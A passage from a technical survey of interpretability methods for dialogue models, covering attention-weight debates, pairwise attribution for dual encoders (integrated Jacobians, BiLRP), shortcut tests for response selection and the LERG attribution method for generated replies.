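None of these figures measures interpretability. The evidence for interpretability is a set of example pictures, mainly three shaded versions of one exchange in which someone complains about unfair friends. With attention alone, nearly all the words had similar weights. With the residual link, some words stood out, but they included "excelling", which the researchers thought arbitrary. When the penalty was added too, the shading looked more reasonable to them, since they expected words such as "buy beer", "nerd" and "friends" to matter. Matching people's expectations shows only that an explanation is plausible, and one example is very little evidence even of that. Li and colleagues left a rigorous evaluation to future work and did not report deleting the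 dark words to see whether the ranking changed.

### How far apart the weights can be

The formulas also limit what such a picture can show. The limits described here follow arithmetically from the printed equations, and Li and colleagues did not publish them as findings.

Take a response of ten words. If a history word is equally similar to all of them, each share is 0.10, so $m_i$ cannot be lower. It is highest when one cosine is 1 and the other nine are −1:

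$$m_i = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 9e^{-1}} \approx 0.45$$

The inputs to the second softmax all lie between 0.10 and about 0.45. The ratio of two final weights is the exponential of the difference between their inputs, so it is at most $e^{0.35} \approx 1.42$. In a history of twenty words, where equal weights would be 0.05, each word's weight must lie between about 0.036 and about 0.07.

Realistic similarities produce even less contrast. Suppose "buy" has a cosine of 0.8 with "much" and 0.1 with the other three words of "How much is it", while "coat" has 0.2 with all four (invented figures). Then $m$ is 0.40 for "buy" and 0.25 for "coat", and "buy" gets 16% more weight. If "coat" had a cosine of 0.9 with all four words, its $m$ would still be 0.25, because the first softmax depends only on the differences between a word's cosines with the response words.

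Li and colleagues chose the cosine for simplicity and said that other similarity functions would work too. Another function would be of limited help, because the second softmax would still receive numbers between 0.10 and 1, so for ten words the ratio could not exceed $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5.

Li and colleagues blamed the flat attention maps on the encoder, which mixes each word with its neighbours. Mixing may well contribute, but the maps would be nearly flat even if every vector described its own word perfectly. The residual link and the penalty can only move weights within the same narrow range. The published maps do show dark and light words, so either the colour scale magnifies small differences or the code differs from the printed formulas.

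The penalty has the same problem. With twenty words and nearly equal weights, each word has a weight of about 0.05 in the attended vector and about 0.95 in the "unattended" one, so the unattended vector contains almost everything. With exactly equal weights, the unattended vector is 19 times the attended one, and multiplying a vector by a constant does not change its mutual information with anything. The retrieval loss then favours putting information about the response into the same vector that the penalty is meant to remove it from. Only small departures from equal weights make it possible to satisfy both. The penalty did raise Recall@1 on Persona by about two points, perhaps because it reduced overfitting, as Li and colleagues also suggest. It could do so without separating important words from unimportant ones.

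There is also a part of the score that the shading leaves out. Multiplying out the two weighted averages gives

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sum_i \sum_j a^x_i\, a^y_j\, (h^x_i \cdot h^y_j)$$

so each pair of words makes an exact contribution. As the weights are nearly equal, any large difference between pairs has to come from the dot products, and a picture of $a^x$ and $a^y$ does not show those. Gradient-based methods for dual encoders score the pairs themselves.

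### Does a high weight mark an important word?

The general debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions took place mostly in 2019, on tasks other than dialogue. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both premises on recurrent networks trained for text classification, question answering and entailment.

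For the premise about agreement, they ranked the words of each input by attention, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages for question answering and entailment were:

| Data | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, encoder without context |
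|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (three artificial tasks) | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.31 | 0.66 to 0.84 |

The last column shows results for a simpler encoder, in which each vector depends on a single word. Agreement is much better for this encoder, which supports the suspicion that attention weights are misleading when the vector at a position also describes other words. Li and colleagues had the same concern about transformers.

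Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor deletion measures a word's true importance, but argued that these two measures agree with each other considerably better than attention agrees with deletion. SNLI was the only exception, so this argument is weakest on entailment. The choice of statistic also matters. Kendall's $\tau$ counts the order of the many unimportant words at the bottom of the list. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, considered it misleading for this reason and used Pearson's correlation instead. For a similar network, they found a correlation of 0.58 between attention and gradients on both SNLI and CNN.

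Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would change a network's prediction. They replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. For many inputs across their datasets, they could find very different weights that gave practically the same output. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap highlighting either is misleading. There were exceptions, such as a network trained to recognise diabetes from hospital notes. A few telling words decided the positive cases, and moving the attention away from them changed the prediction.

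In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set single attention weights to zero in text classifiers. If the word with the largest weight were responsible for a decision, removing that weight should often change the decision, but in the vast majority of cases it did not. They still called the single-weight results tentatively positive, while noting many cases in which the largest weight mattered hardly more than a random one. An unchanged decision does not prove that the word was irrelevant, because a document can contain plenty of other evidence for the same label.

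### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the experiments on agreement but disputed those that replaced the weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each input, so they did not show that any network would produce such weights. The search was also easy, because a two-way classifier outputs a single number and an average film review in the data has 179 weights to adjust. Even if other weights produce the same output, attention may still be *an* explanation, though not the only one.

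Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests, the simplest of which replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, this made almost no difference (on one of them, F1, a measure of classification quality, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones), so they excluded both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Li and colleagues' ablation comes close to this test, since the plain dual encoder gives all words equal weight. By that standard, attention was hardly needed on Persona.

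Another test trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, which makes the extreme weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive. RAP-Net's inconsistent patterns suggest that dialogue models need the same check.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. This avoided their own objection about detached weights, and the results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On all four remaining datasets, the new networks classified as well as the original with clearly different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

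In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the alternative weights with the original ones by fixing each set in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with those of the original recurrent network. It scored only 0.700 with the alternative weights, which came from a network trained to produce weights different from the original ones. So ordinary attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but this result doesn't show what the recurrent network did with those words.

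Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether we want plausible or faithful explanations. They tested only two-way classification, where they argued it is easy to find different weights that give the same output, and left question answering and entailment to later work. In dialogue, a retrieval model scores every candidate and a generator gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so weights that leave the entire output unchanged should be harder to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the weights was already less successful on the CNN questions, the most open-ended task that Jain and Wallace used. If we require only that the same candidate stays on top, such weights become much easier to find.

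### Similar vectors at every position

Mohankumar and colleagues had a diagnosis for weights that make no difference. The classifier receives a weighted average $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. If all the vectors $h_t$ are the same, $c$ is that vector whatever the weights, and if they are merely similar, shuffling the weights changes $c$ only slightly. They measured the similarity as the average cosine between each of the $n$ vectors and their mean $\mu$:

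$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \cos(h_t, \mu)$$

A value of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. The recurrent networks had values between 0.43 and 0.77, including 0.56 on SNLI and 0.45 on CNN. Vectors with random directions had values of 0.27 on SNLI and 0.04 on CNN.

As a remedy, the researchers added conicity to the training loss, which pushed the vectors apart. On SNLI, an entailment dataset, conicity fell to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.0%. On CNN, accuracy fell by almost five points. Shuffling the weights now changed the output much more. Agreement with gradients rose on all the question-answering data, for example from 0.16 to 0.70 on the second bAbI task. On SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51, although people comparing heatmaps found those of the modified network more plausible in 62.2% of the examples.

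Question answering was a partial exception even before the remedy. Mohankumar and colleagues removed vectors in order of attention, highest first, until the decision changed. On several datasets they had to remove a large share of the vectors, but in question answering the decision changed quickly because attention tended to fall on the answer itself, which appears in the passage. A dialogue response such as "How much is it?" appears nowhere in the clerk's remarks. The exception might therefore apply to turns that are effectively question answering, but it is unlikely to apply to most conversation.

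In the attentive dual encoder, weights can be uninformative because they are nearly equal. The residual link may make the vectors more varied, much as the conicity term does, but shuffling nearly equal weights barely changes a weighted average, however varied the vectors are. The weights differ by a factor of at most 1.42, so shuffling them would probably change few rankings.

### Attention over a long conversation

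Jain and Wallace did not test models that generate text. Some direct evidence on generated replies comes from the user study of LERG, a method for attributing a reply to words of the message. In that study, words chosen by attention did no better than randomly chosen words. Researchers studying chat models have looked at attention more coarsely, measuring how much goes to a whole block of text.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied why chat models drift from their system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the last message with a test question and scored the reply with a short program, for instance one that detects French. On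 average over 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to adopt its partner's.

To look for a cause, they added up the attention weights on all the tokens of the system prompt $s$ when the model generates the token after position $t$:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in s} \alpha_{t,i}$$

A transformer computes attention many times in parallel, and each computation is called a head. In one head of LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations, $\pi(t)$ stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution doesn't explain this pattern, because evenly spread attention would make $\pi(t)$ fall smoothly as the text grew, whoever was writing. The researchers suggest that the vectors of the model's own words lie in a narrow cone around those of the prompt, while the user's words widen that cone. They proved a version of this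 for a simplified transformer.

Li, Liu and colleagues say their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together. To test the link, they used split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention in every head from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales the other weights down to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. On LLaMA2-chat-70B, stronger interventions made the model follow its instructions better but reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy on MMLU, split-softmax improved instruction-following at least as much as repeating the system prompt before user messages.

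This is better evidence than a heatmap, because changing the weights changed the behaviour. It shows that attention to the prompt influences whether the model obeys it. It is less certain that the natural fall in attention causes the drift. Extra attention might strengthen any instruction, even one the model is still following. Split-softmax also did better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition did better later, when there was more lost attention to restore. The researchers call the causal link a hypothesis. The account is also limited to whether a reply is in French and doesn't explain why the model chose that particular French sentence.

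### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) continues research on the older question, using recurrent entailment models. For transformers, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and reject both extremes. In their view, pictures of attention are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervention, chiefly by switching off a head and measuring what the model can no longer do. They cite a study of the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier transformer, in which most heads contributed little and those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

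If two attention heads do the same job, switching off either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, much as deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs. Kadem and Zheng describe a milder version that replaces the head's output with its average.

A head's importance also doesn't show which part of the dialogue history led to a response. To find that out, we would have to change the attention to particular words, as split-softmax does for the system prompt. In the silk coat example, we could block the reply's attention to "handmade" and see whether the model still asks about the price. But by the upper layers, the vectors at neighbouring positions also carry information about "handmade", so the word could still influence the reply. Blocking attention to "handmade" from every position in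 every layer would amount to deleting the word, and would have the same problems as deletion.

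## Attributing a retrieval score to pairs of words

Most attribution methods give each input word a single number, which suits a classifier. A dual encoder's score is a product of two encodings, so a word in the dialogue history can raise or lower the score only in combination with words in the candidate response.

### A word has no importance of its own

In this example, an encoder adds up two-dimensional word vectors, where the first coordinate relates to money and the second to clothes. The vectors are invented, and the example omits the less important words. In the history, "buy" is (2, 0) and "coat" is (1, 2), so the history vector is (3, 2). In "How much is it?", "much" is (2, −2) and "it" is (0, 1). They add up to (2, −1), and the score is 3·2 + 2·(−1) = 4. In "May I try this one on?", "try" is (−1, 2) and "one" is (0, 1), which gives (−1, 3) and a score of 3. The model chooses "How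 much is it?" because its score is higher.

Each score splits exactly into products of one history word and one candidate word:

| History word | "much" | "it" | Total for the price question | "try" | "one" | Total for trying it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| coat | −2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

"Buy" adds 4 to one candidate's score and takes 2 off the other's, so we can only measure its importance for a particular candidate. Ordinary attribution can then produce a total for each word, but the totals don't show how pairs of words interact. Judged by its total, "coat" seems irrelevant to the price question, although it conflicts with "much" and agrees with "it".

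The totals are still the right numbers for explaining why the model chose one response rather than another. Subtracting the other response's totals from the price question's shows that "buy" contributes 6 to the price question's lead and "coat" contributes −5, for a total lead of 1. The scores for individual pairs can't be subtracted this way because the two candidates contain different words.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation about linear encoders. A transformer is nonlinear, and its vector for "coat" depends on the rest of the sentence. Dividing its score among pairs of words requires second-order attribution, which measures how the score changes when both texts change together.

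### Integrated Jacobians

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients, a method for models with one input, to models that pass two texts through the same encoder $e$ and compare the results. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, called the reference, to the real input.

With a history $x$, a candidate $y$ and a reference for each, the part of the score that needs both texts is

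$$s(x,y) - s(x,r_y) - s(r_x,y) + s(r_x,r_y) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}$$

The left side equals an integral of the score's second derivative, taken once with respect to each text. Since the score is $\sum_k e_k(x)\,e_k(y)$, this derivative is a sum of products with one factor from each text, and each factor can be integrated separately:

$$A_{ij} = (x - r_x)_i \Big(\sum_k J^x_{ki} J^y_{kj}\Big) (y - r_y)_j \qquad\qquad J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k\big(r_x + \alpha (x - r_x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

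$J^x$ is the integrated Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each component $k$ of the text vector is to each number $i$ in the input, averaged along the line. Adding up the entries that belong to the same pair of tokens gives a matrix with one row per history token and one column per candidate token. The derivation does not depend on the two encoders being identical, so it also applies to dialogue models with a separate encoder for candidates.

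Möller and colleagues wanted the entries to sum to the score, which requires the three terms containing a reference to be zero. They used a row of padding tokens (blank fillers) as the reference and subtracted its vector from every text vector, which made the reference a zero vector. A zero vector has no direction, so they had to replace cosine similarity with the dot product. They then fine-tuned the model to work with these changes.

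The changes made the model somewhat worse. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation between the ratings and the best model's cosine scores was 85.9 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), compared with 87.6 for the ordinary version. But the matrix explains the dot product, and with the dot product the adjusted model reached only 82.6. In response selection, even the subtraction alone could change which candidate wins. If $c$ is the reference's vector, then

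$$(u-c)\cdot(v-c) = u\cdot v - u\cdot c - c\cdot v + c\cdot c$$

For a given history, $c \cdot v$ is the only new term that differs between candidates, so it raises or lowers each candidate's score by an amount that does not depend on the conversation. A matrix for the adjusted model therefore does not quite explain the original model.

A 2024 version of the method works on unmodified models. Its approximate attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones, according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), a survey that shares an author with the method. In an unmodified encoder, the reference terms are generally not zero, so the entries may not sum to the score.

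### How exact the matrix is

A computer approximates the integral with an average over $N$ points on the line. At each point, it computes one gradient per component of the text vector, for each of the two texts. With 768 components and 50 points, that is 76,800 gradients, though many can be computed in parallel. The difference between the sum of the matrix's entries and the score shows how large the approximation error is.

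For their best model, Möller and colleagues got an average error of 0.005 with 50 points, but only when they attributed the score to the vectors in the ninth layer. The seventh layer needed 1,000 points to reach 0.002. For layers below the seventh, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 points, the most they could use. So a row labelled "coat" is only partly about the word "coat", as with attention weights. Another model of the same depth had an error of 0.01 at the input itself.

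The matrix also depends on the choice of layer. At layer eleven, 38% of the entries were negative, and in one example the word "poorly" correctly counted against a match. At the output, 95% of the entries were positive and the effect of "poorly" had disappeared. The attentive dual encoder scores a pair by comparing the final word vectors directly, so it might miss such conflicts too.

The darkest cells of a heatmap stand out, but they can be a poor guide to the score. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Reducing the standard deviation to below 5 points required including at least 78% of the pairs. For a history of twenty tokens and a response of ten, that would be 156 of the 200 cells.

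Möller and colleagues call their attributions provably correct because they sum to the prediction. But a matrix with the whole score in one cell would have the same total, and a different reference could distribute the same score differently. Opitz and colleagues are more cautious and say that no method in their survey is guaranteed to be faithful.

### BiLRP

The older method, BiLRP, comes from Eberle and colleagues. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with an output and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. BiLRP does this separately for every component $m$ of the two text vectors and multiplies the results:

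$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m} \mathrm{LRP}(e_m, x)_i \cdot \mathrm{LRP}(e_m, y)_j$$

This attribution needs no reference input. In networks with simple rectifier units and no bias terms (constants added inside the network), the entries sum exactly to the score.

To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the output of a hand-written program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network did so almost perfectly. If it does the task the way the program does, the correct explanation is the set of matching digits. BiLRP came closer to this explanation than three simpler methods did.

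In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to text and designed a similar test. They trained a transformer to count the nouns that two sentences share, so a shared "the" should contribute nothing. BiLRP's matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for a method based on plain second derivatives. Comparing the final word vectors scored 0.67, even though it mostly highlighted identical words whether or not they were nouns.

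BiLRP treats a transformer's attention weights as constants during the backward pass so that the shares add up. It can therefore miss part of a word's influence when the word affects the score by changing the attention weights. Bias terms also absorb a little of the score.

Attributing the score of one sentence pair took about two minutes on a 12 GB graphics card, with 768 backward passes for each sentence. But the two halves of the formula are independent, so a retrieval system could compute each candidate's half once and store it, as it does with the candidate vectors.

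### Similar sentences and suitable replies

None of the papers cited here tests integrated Jacobians or BiLRP on dialogue responses. Möller and colleagues used only the sentence-similarity benchmark. Vasileiou and Eberle used it and two other sets of rated sentence pairs. They describe one of their studies as biomedical text retrieval, but it used a hundred sentence pairs that experts had rated for similarity and did not involve searching through documents.

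The survey does cover one method built for search, ColBERT. It keeps a vector for every token, finds the passage token that best matches each query token, and adds up the similarities of these matches, so the matched pairs are easy to read off. But Opitz and colleagues warn that the pairs can be deceptive, because here too each vector reflects more than its own word.

The same mathematics applies to dialogue, since a dual encoder scores a reply by the same kind of product, but the pictures may be harder to interpret. In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, "not good" is matched with "bad", whereas "How much is it?" and "I want to buy a silk coat" are linked mainly by the usual order of events in a shop.

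### Candidates on the right topic

An explanation of response selection should at least show whether the model chose a candidate because it continues the conversation or only because it is on the same topic. There is good evidence that some models choose by topic. Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, trained models on the Ubuntu chat logs to find the true reply among ten candidates. For a second test, they replaced one of the nine wrong candidates with a copy of a random turn from the conversation history. The original turn stayed in the history, so choosing the copy meant repeating something already said.

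The models were cross-encoders based on BERT and ELECTRA, two pre-trained transformers. Their Recall@1, in per cent, was:

| Model | Ordinary candidates | With a copied turn |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0 | 19.9 |
| BERT with further pre-training on Ubuntu text | 86.2 | 20.3 |
| ELECTRA | 82.6 | 30.4 |
| ELECTRA with further pre-training on Ubuntu text | 86.1 | 32.9 |

Further pre-training raised BERT's score by about four points on the ordinary test and by almost nothing on the harder one. The copied turn seems to have caused most of the errors, judging by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the true reply's rank. It was 0.596 over the four models, and would have been 0.63 if the true reply had come second whenever it didn't come first. So when the true reply didn't come first, it usually still ranked above the random candidates and behind only one other, presumably the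 copy.

Random wrong answers encourage this shortcut because, if they come from other conversations, a model can reject most of them by topic alone. The attentive dual encoder is trained against replies to other histories, so its training encourages the same shortcut. Whang and colleagues did not test dual encoders, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

Training on three extra tasks reduced the problem. The tasks were finding where a missing turn belongs, spotting a turn from another conversation, and picking out which of several shuffled turns came just before the last one. Average Recall@1 rose from 84.2 to 86.2 on the ordinary test and from 25.9 to 37.7 on the test with a copied turn. Without the extra tasks, scores on the copied-turn test tended to get worse as training went on.

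The test is harsh in one respect, because people seldom repeat an earlier turn word for word, so training would have done little to teach the models that a copy is wrong. A copied "thanks" may also be a reasonable reply. New sentences that reuse the conversation's vocabulary are a fairer challenge. Gupta and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, generate such candidates automatically, either by masking parts of a text and filling them in or by writing from keywords. They also report that reliance on similar content makes models less sensitive to contradictions and wrong time expressions. *DRE* (2025), a paper on evaluating dialogue, gives instructions for writing irrelevant replies that use content words from the conversation or words that often occur with them, such as "flexibility" and "injuries" for "acrobatics".

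### Testing an explanation method with a known shortcut

If researchers already know why a model ranks one candidate above others, they can check whether an explanation method finds that reason. Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to uncover a shortcut in an image network, which rated frames of a football video as similar partly because of a stationary corner flag behind the player. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also uses BiLRP to explain similarity between images. But nobody had designed these networks to use such a shortcut, so there was no complete answer to check the explanations against.

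Whang and colleagues' copied turns could supply a simple but weak test for dialogue, once someone has confirmed that a dual encoder also wrongly prefers them. If the encoder ranks the clerk's own "They're all handmade" above "How much is it?" as the customer's next turn, a second-order method should give a large positive value to the pair "handmade" and "handmade". The test is weak because a program that highlights identical words without using the model would also pass.

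A better version would plant the shortcut in the training data, as in the noun-counting test. Researchers could train a dual encoder on altered conversations in which the true reply always repeats a noun from the history, while the wrong candidates repeat just as many words but no nouns. They would first check that the model uses the shortcut by swapping the repeated noun for another and seeing whether the true reply drops in rank. If it does, a faithful matrix should have large values for the shared nouns and small ones for other shared words. For a second model trained without this pattern, the difference should shrink or vanish. A program that only colours identical words would fail because it would produce the same picture for both models.

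Passing would show that a method can detect repeated words, which is easier than recognising a model that follows a conversation. In the silk coat example, a large value for "buy" and "much" could equally come from a model that merely associates shopping with prices or from one that has learned when customers ask about them. Adding a turn in which the clerk gives the price would help distinguish the two. If the model still ranks "How much is it?" first, it is probably matching the topic, even if the word pairs look reasonable.

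## Attributing a generated response to words of the message

A dual encoder compares two finished texts, so its score can be divided among pairs of words, one from each text. A generator starts with only the message (the text it replies to) and produces the response token by token, but its explanation can still be a grid with one row per message word and one column per response token. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called LERG for filling in this grid. LERG needs only the probability that the model gives to each token, so it works on any generator that exposes these probabilities.

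### LIME and the Shapley value, one token at a time

LERG adapts two methods that researchers had mostly used on classifiers. Both delete words from the input and record the probability of the output, but they compute word scores from these probabilities differently.

LIME fits a linear formula. Let $\tilde x$ be a copy of the message with some words missing, and let $z$ list which words remain, with 1 for present and 0 for missing. LIME looks for the weights $\Phi$ that minimise

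$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big(P(y \mid \tilde x) - \Phi^\top z\big)^2$$

where most of the copies are close to the original. Each word's weight is its score.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine adding the words to an empty message one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the probability of $y$ rises when word $x_i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all orders:

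$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq x \setminus \{x_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|x|-|S|-1)!}{|x|!}\,\big[P(y \mid S \cup \{x_i\}) - P(y \mid S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $x_i$. The words' scores add up to the probability with the full message minus the probability with an empty one. A message of 20 words has over a million subsets, so in practice researchers sample some of them.

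To use either method on a generator, we can treat each response token as a separate classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes and the earlier response tokens as given. Tuan and colleagues object that this compares response tokens unfairly. Suppose the word "price" in a message raises the probability of "dollars" from 0.01 to 0.10 and that of "is" from 0.50 to 0.60 (invented figures). The differences are 0.09 and 0.10, so "is" seems to depend on "price" slightly more than "dollars" does. But "dollars" became ten times as likely (a log ratio of 2.30), and "is" only 1.2 times as likely (a log ratio of 0.18).

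Log ratios also suit dialogue better, where even a good reply has a very low probability.

### The two versions of LERG

LERG_L is based on LIME. It divides each probability by the probability that the response token $y_j$ has with the full message:

$$\Phi_j = \arg\min_{\Phi_j}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left(\frac{P(y_j \mid \tilde x, y_{<j})}{P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})} - \Phi_j^\top z\right)^2$$

For a given response token, the divisor is constant, so it scales every score in that token's column equally. LIME and LERG_L therefore rank the message words identically for that token if they use the same samples. They can differ only when someone compares columns or adds them up to get one score per message word.

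Tuan and colleagues wanted a log ratio here too, but dropped the logarithm to keep the fit simple, arguing that this does not affect the order of the scores. That is true for single deletions, but averaging can change the order. Suppose that deleting one word leaves 1% of a token's probability in one context and 100% in another, while deleting a second word leaves 40% in both. The second word has the lower average ratio (0.40 against 0.505), which makes it look more important, but the first has the lower average log ratio (−2.30 against −0.92).

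LERG_S is based on the Shapley value and keeps the logarithm:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{S \subseteq x \setminus \{x_i\}}\big[\log P(y_j \mid S \cup \{x_i\}, y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid S, y_{<j})\big]$$

As an example, take the two-word message "coat price" and the response token "dollars", again with invented figures:

| Words present | Log-probability of "dollars" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | 0.7% |
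| "coat" | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| "price" | −3 | 5.0% |
| both | −1 | 36.8% |

"Coat" adds 0.5 if it is added first and 2 if it is added after "price", so its exact Shapley score is the average, 1.25. "Price" adds 2 if it is added first and 3.5 if it is added second, which gives 2.75. The two scores sum to 4, the full rise from −5 to −1. Deleting each word from the complete message would instead give scores of 2 and 3.5, which sum to 5.5 because each deletion also removes the benefit of having the two words together. With plain probabilities, the Shapley values would be 0.16 for "coat" and 0.20 for "price". "Coat" would then look almost as important as "price", because nearly all of the rise in probability occurs only when both words are present.

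### Three properties, and what sampling does to them

Tuan and colleagues propose three properties that an explanation of a generated text should have.

- **Unbiased approximation:** the whole grid adds up to the difference that the message makes to the response, $\sum_j \sum_i \Phi_{ij} \approx \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the probability of the response without the message.
- **Consistency:** if adding a message word always changes one response token more than another, whatever other words are present, the word has a higher score for that token.
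- **Cause identification:** if adding one message word always makes a response token more probable than adding another word would, the first word has the higher score.

They offer proofs that LERG has all three properties. According to them, the ordinary Shapley value has consistency and cause identification, and LIME has cause identification if its fit reaches the optimum. The two conditions that contain "always" are demanding. It is easy to check that "price" contributes more to "dollars" than "coat" does in "coat price", but in a message of 20 words the comparison has to hold for every subset of the other 18, and the property guarantees nothing if it fails for even one.

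The sampled version of LERG_S takes a plain average over the sampled subsets, without the weights in the Shapley formula that an unbiased approximation depends on. With two words this makes no difference, because the other word is either present or absent and the formula weights both cases equally, but with three words it can change the scores. Suppose that three words raise the log-probability by 4, but only when all of them are present. The exact score is 1.33 for each word, for a total of 4. If the sampler draws every subset equally often, a plain average gives each word only 1, for a total of 3, because just one of the four subsets of the other two words leads to the rise.

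The experiments also departed from exact weighting by using 1,000 altered copies per message and changing at most half of the words in each. Taken literally, this limit rules out the empty message in the example above, so "coat" gets 2 and "price" gets 3.5, the same as for simple deletion. The limit keeps the altered messages closer to real ones, which partly answers the usual objection to deletion tests, but the scores may not add up to the right total. "Price" still ranks above "coat", and the tests of LERG use only the ranking.

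### Removing words and keeping words

Tuan and colleagues fine-tuned two generators, a GPT model and DialoGPT, on DailyDialog. The models had test-set perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83, respectively. They ranked the words of each message with several methods and tested the rankings in two ways. In the first test, they removed the top-ranked words and divided the new perplexity by the old one. A ratio of 1 means that removing the words made no difference, and a higher ratio indicates a better ranking. In the second test, they kept only the top-ranked words, so a lower perplexity indicates a better ranking.

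The published code, *LERG*, comes with these figures:

| Words ranked by | Top 10% removed | Top 30% removed | Top 50% removed | Perplexity with only the top half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 13.18 |
| Attention | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 13.47 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 12.79 |
| LIME | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 12.35 |
| LERG_L | 1.14 | 1.56 | 1.86 | 12.01 |
| Shapley | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.94 | 12.14 |
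| LERG_S | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.21 | 11.57 |

LERG_S is clearly ahead in both tests. LERG_L is only slightly ahead of LIME, as we would expect if the two methods differ only in how they scale the columns. Attention is no better than random until half of the words have been removed. Tuan and colleagues found the same pattern for LERG_S and the Shapley value on Persona-Chat (where they left out the persona) and on a model that summarises news.

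LERG_S leads partly because of what the tests measure. Perplexity is a function of the log-probability of the human reply, which LERG_S divides among the words, while LIME and the Shapley value divide the plain probability. In later work on summaries, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations based on several measures of change in the output. In two of three comparisons, the explanation that used the same measure as the test generally did best. But explanations based on log-probability also did well when the test used a different measure, so the match may not fully account for the advantage of LERG_S.

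Perplexity with half of the message, chosen by LERG_S, was lower than either model's perplexity with the complete message. Tuan and colleagues think this is because LERG_S leaves out words that make the model more uncertain. This is plausible, but LERG_S also chooses the words using the human reply, which a model in use doesn't have. Knowing the reply makes it possible to shorten the message so that the reply is easier to predict.

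### Guessing the reply from a fifth of the words

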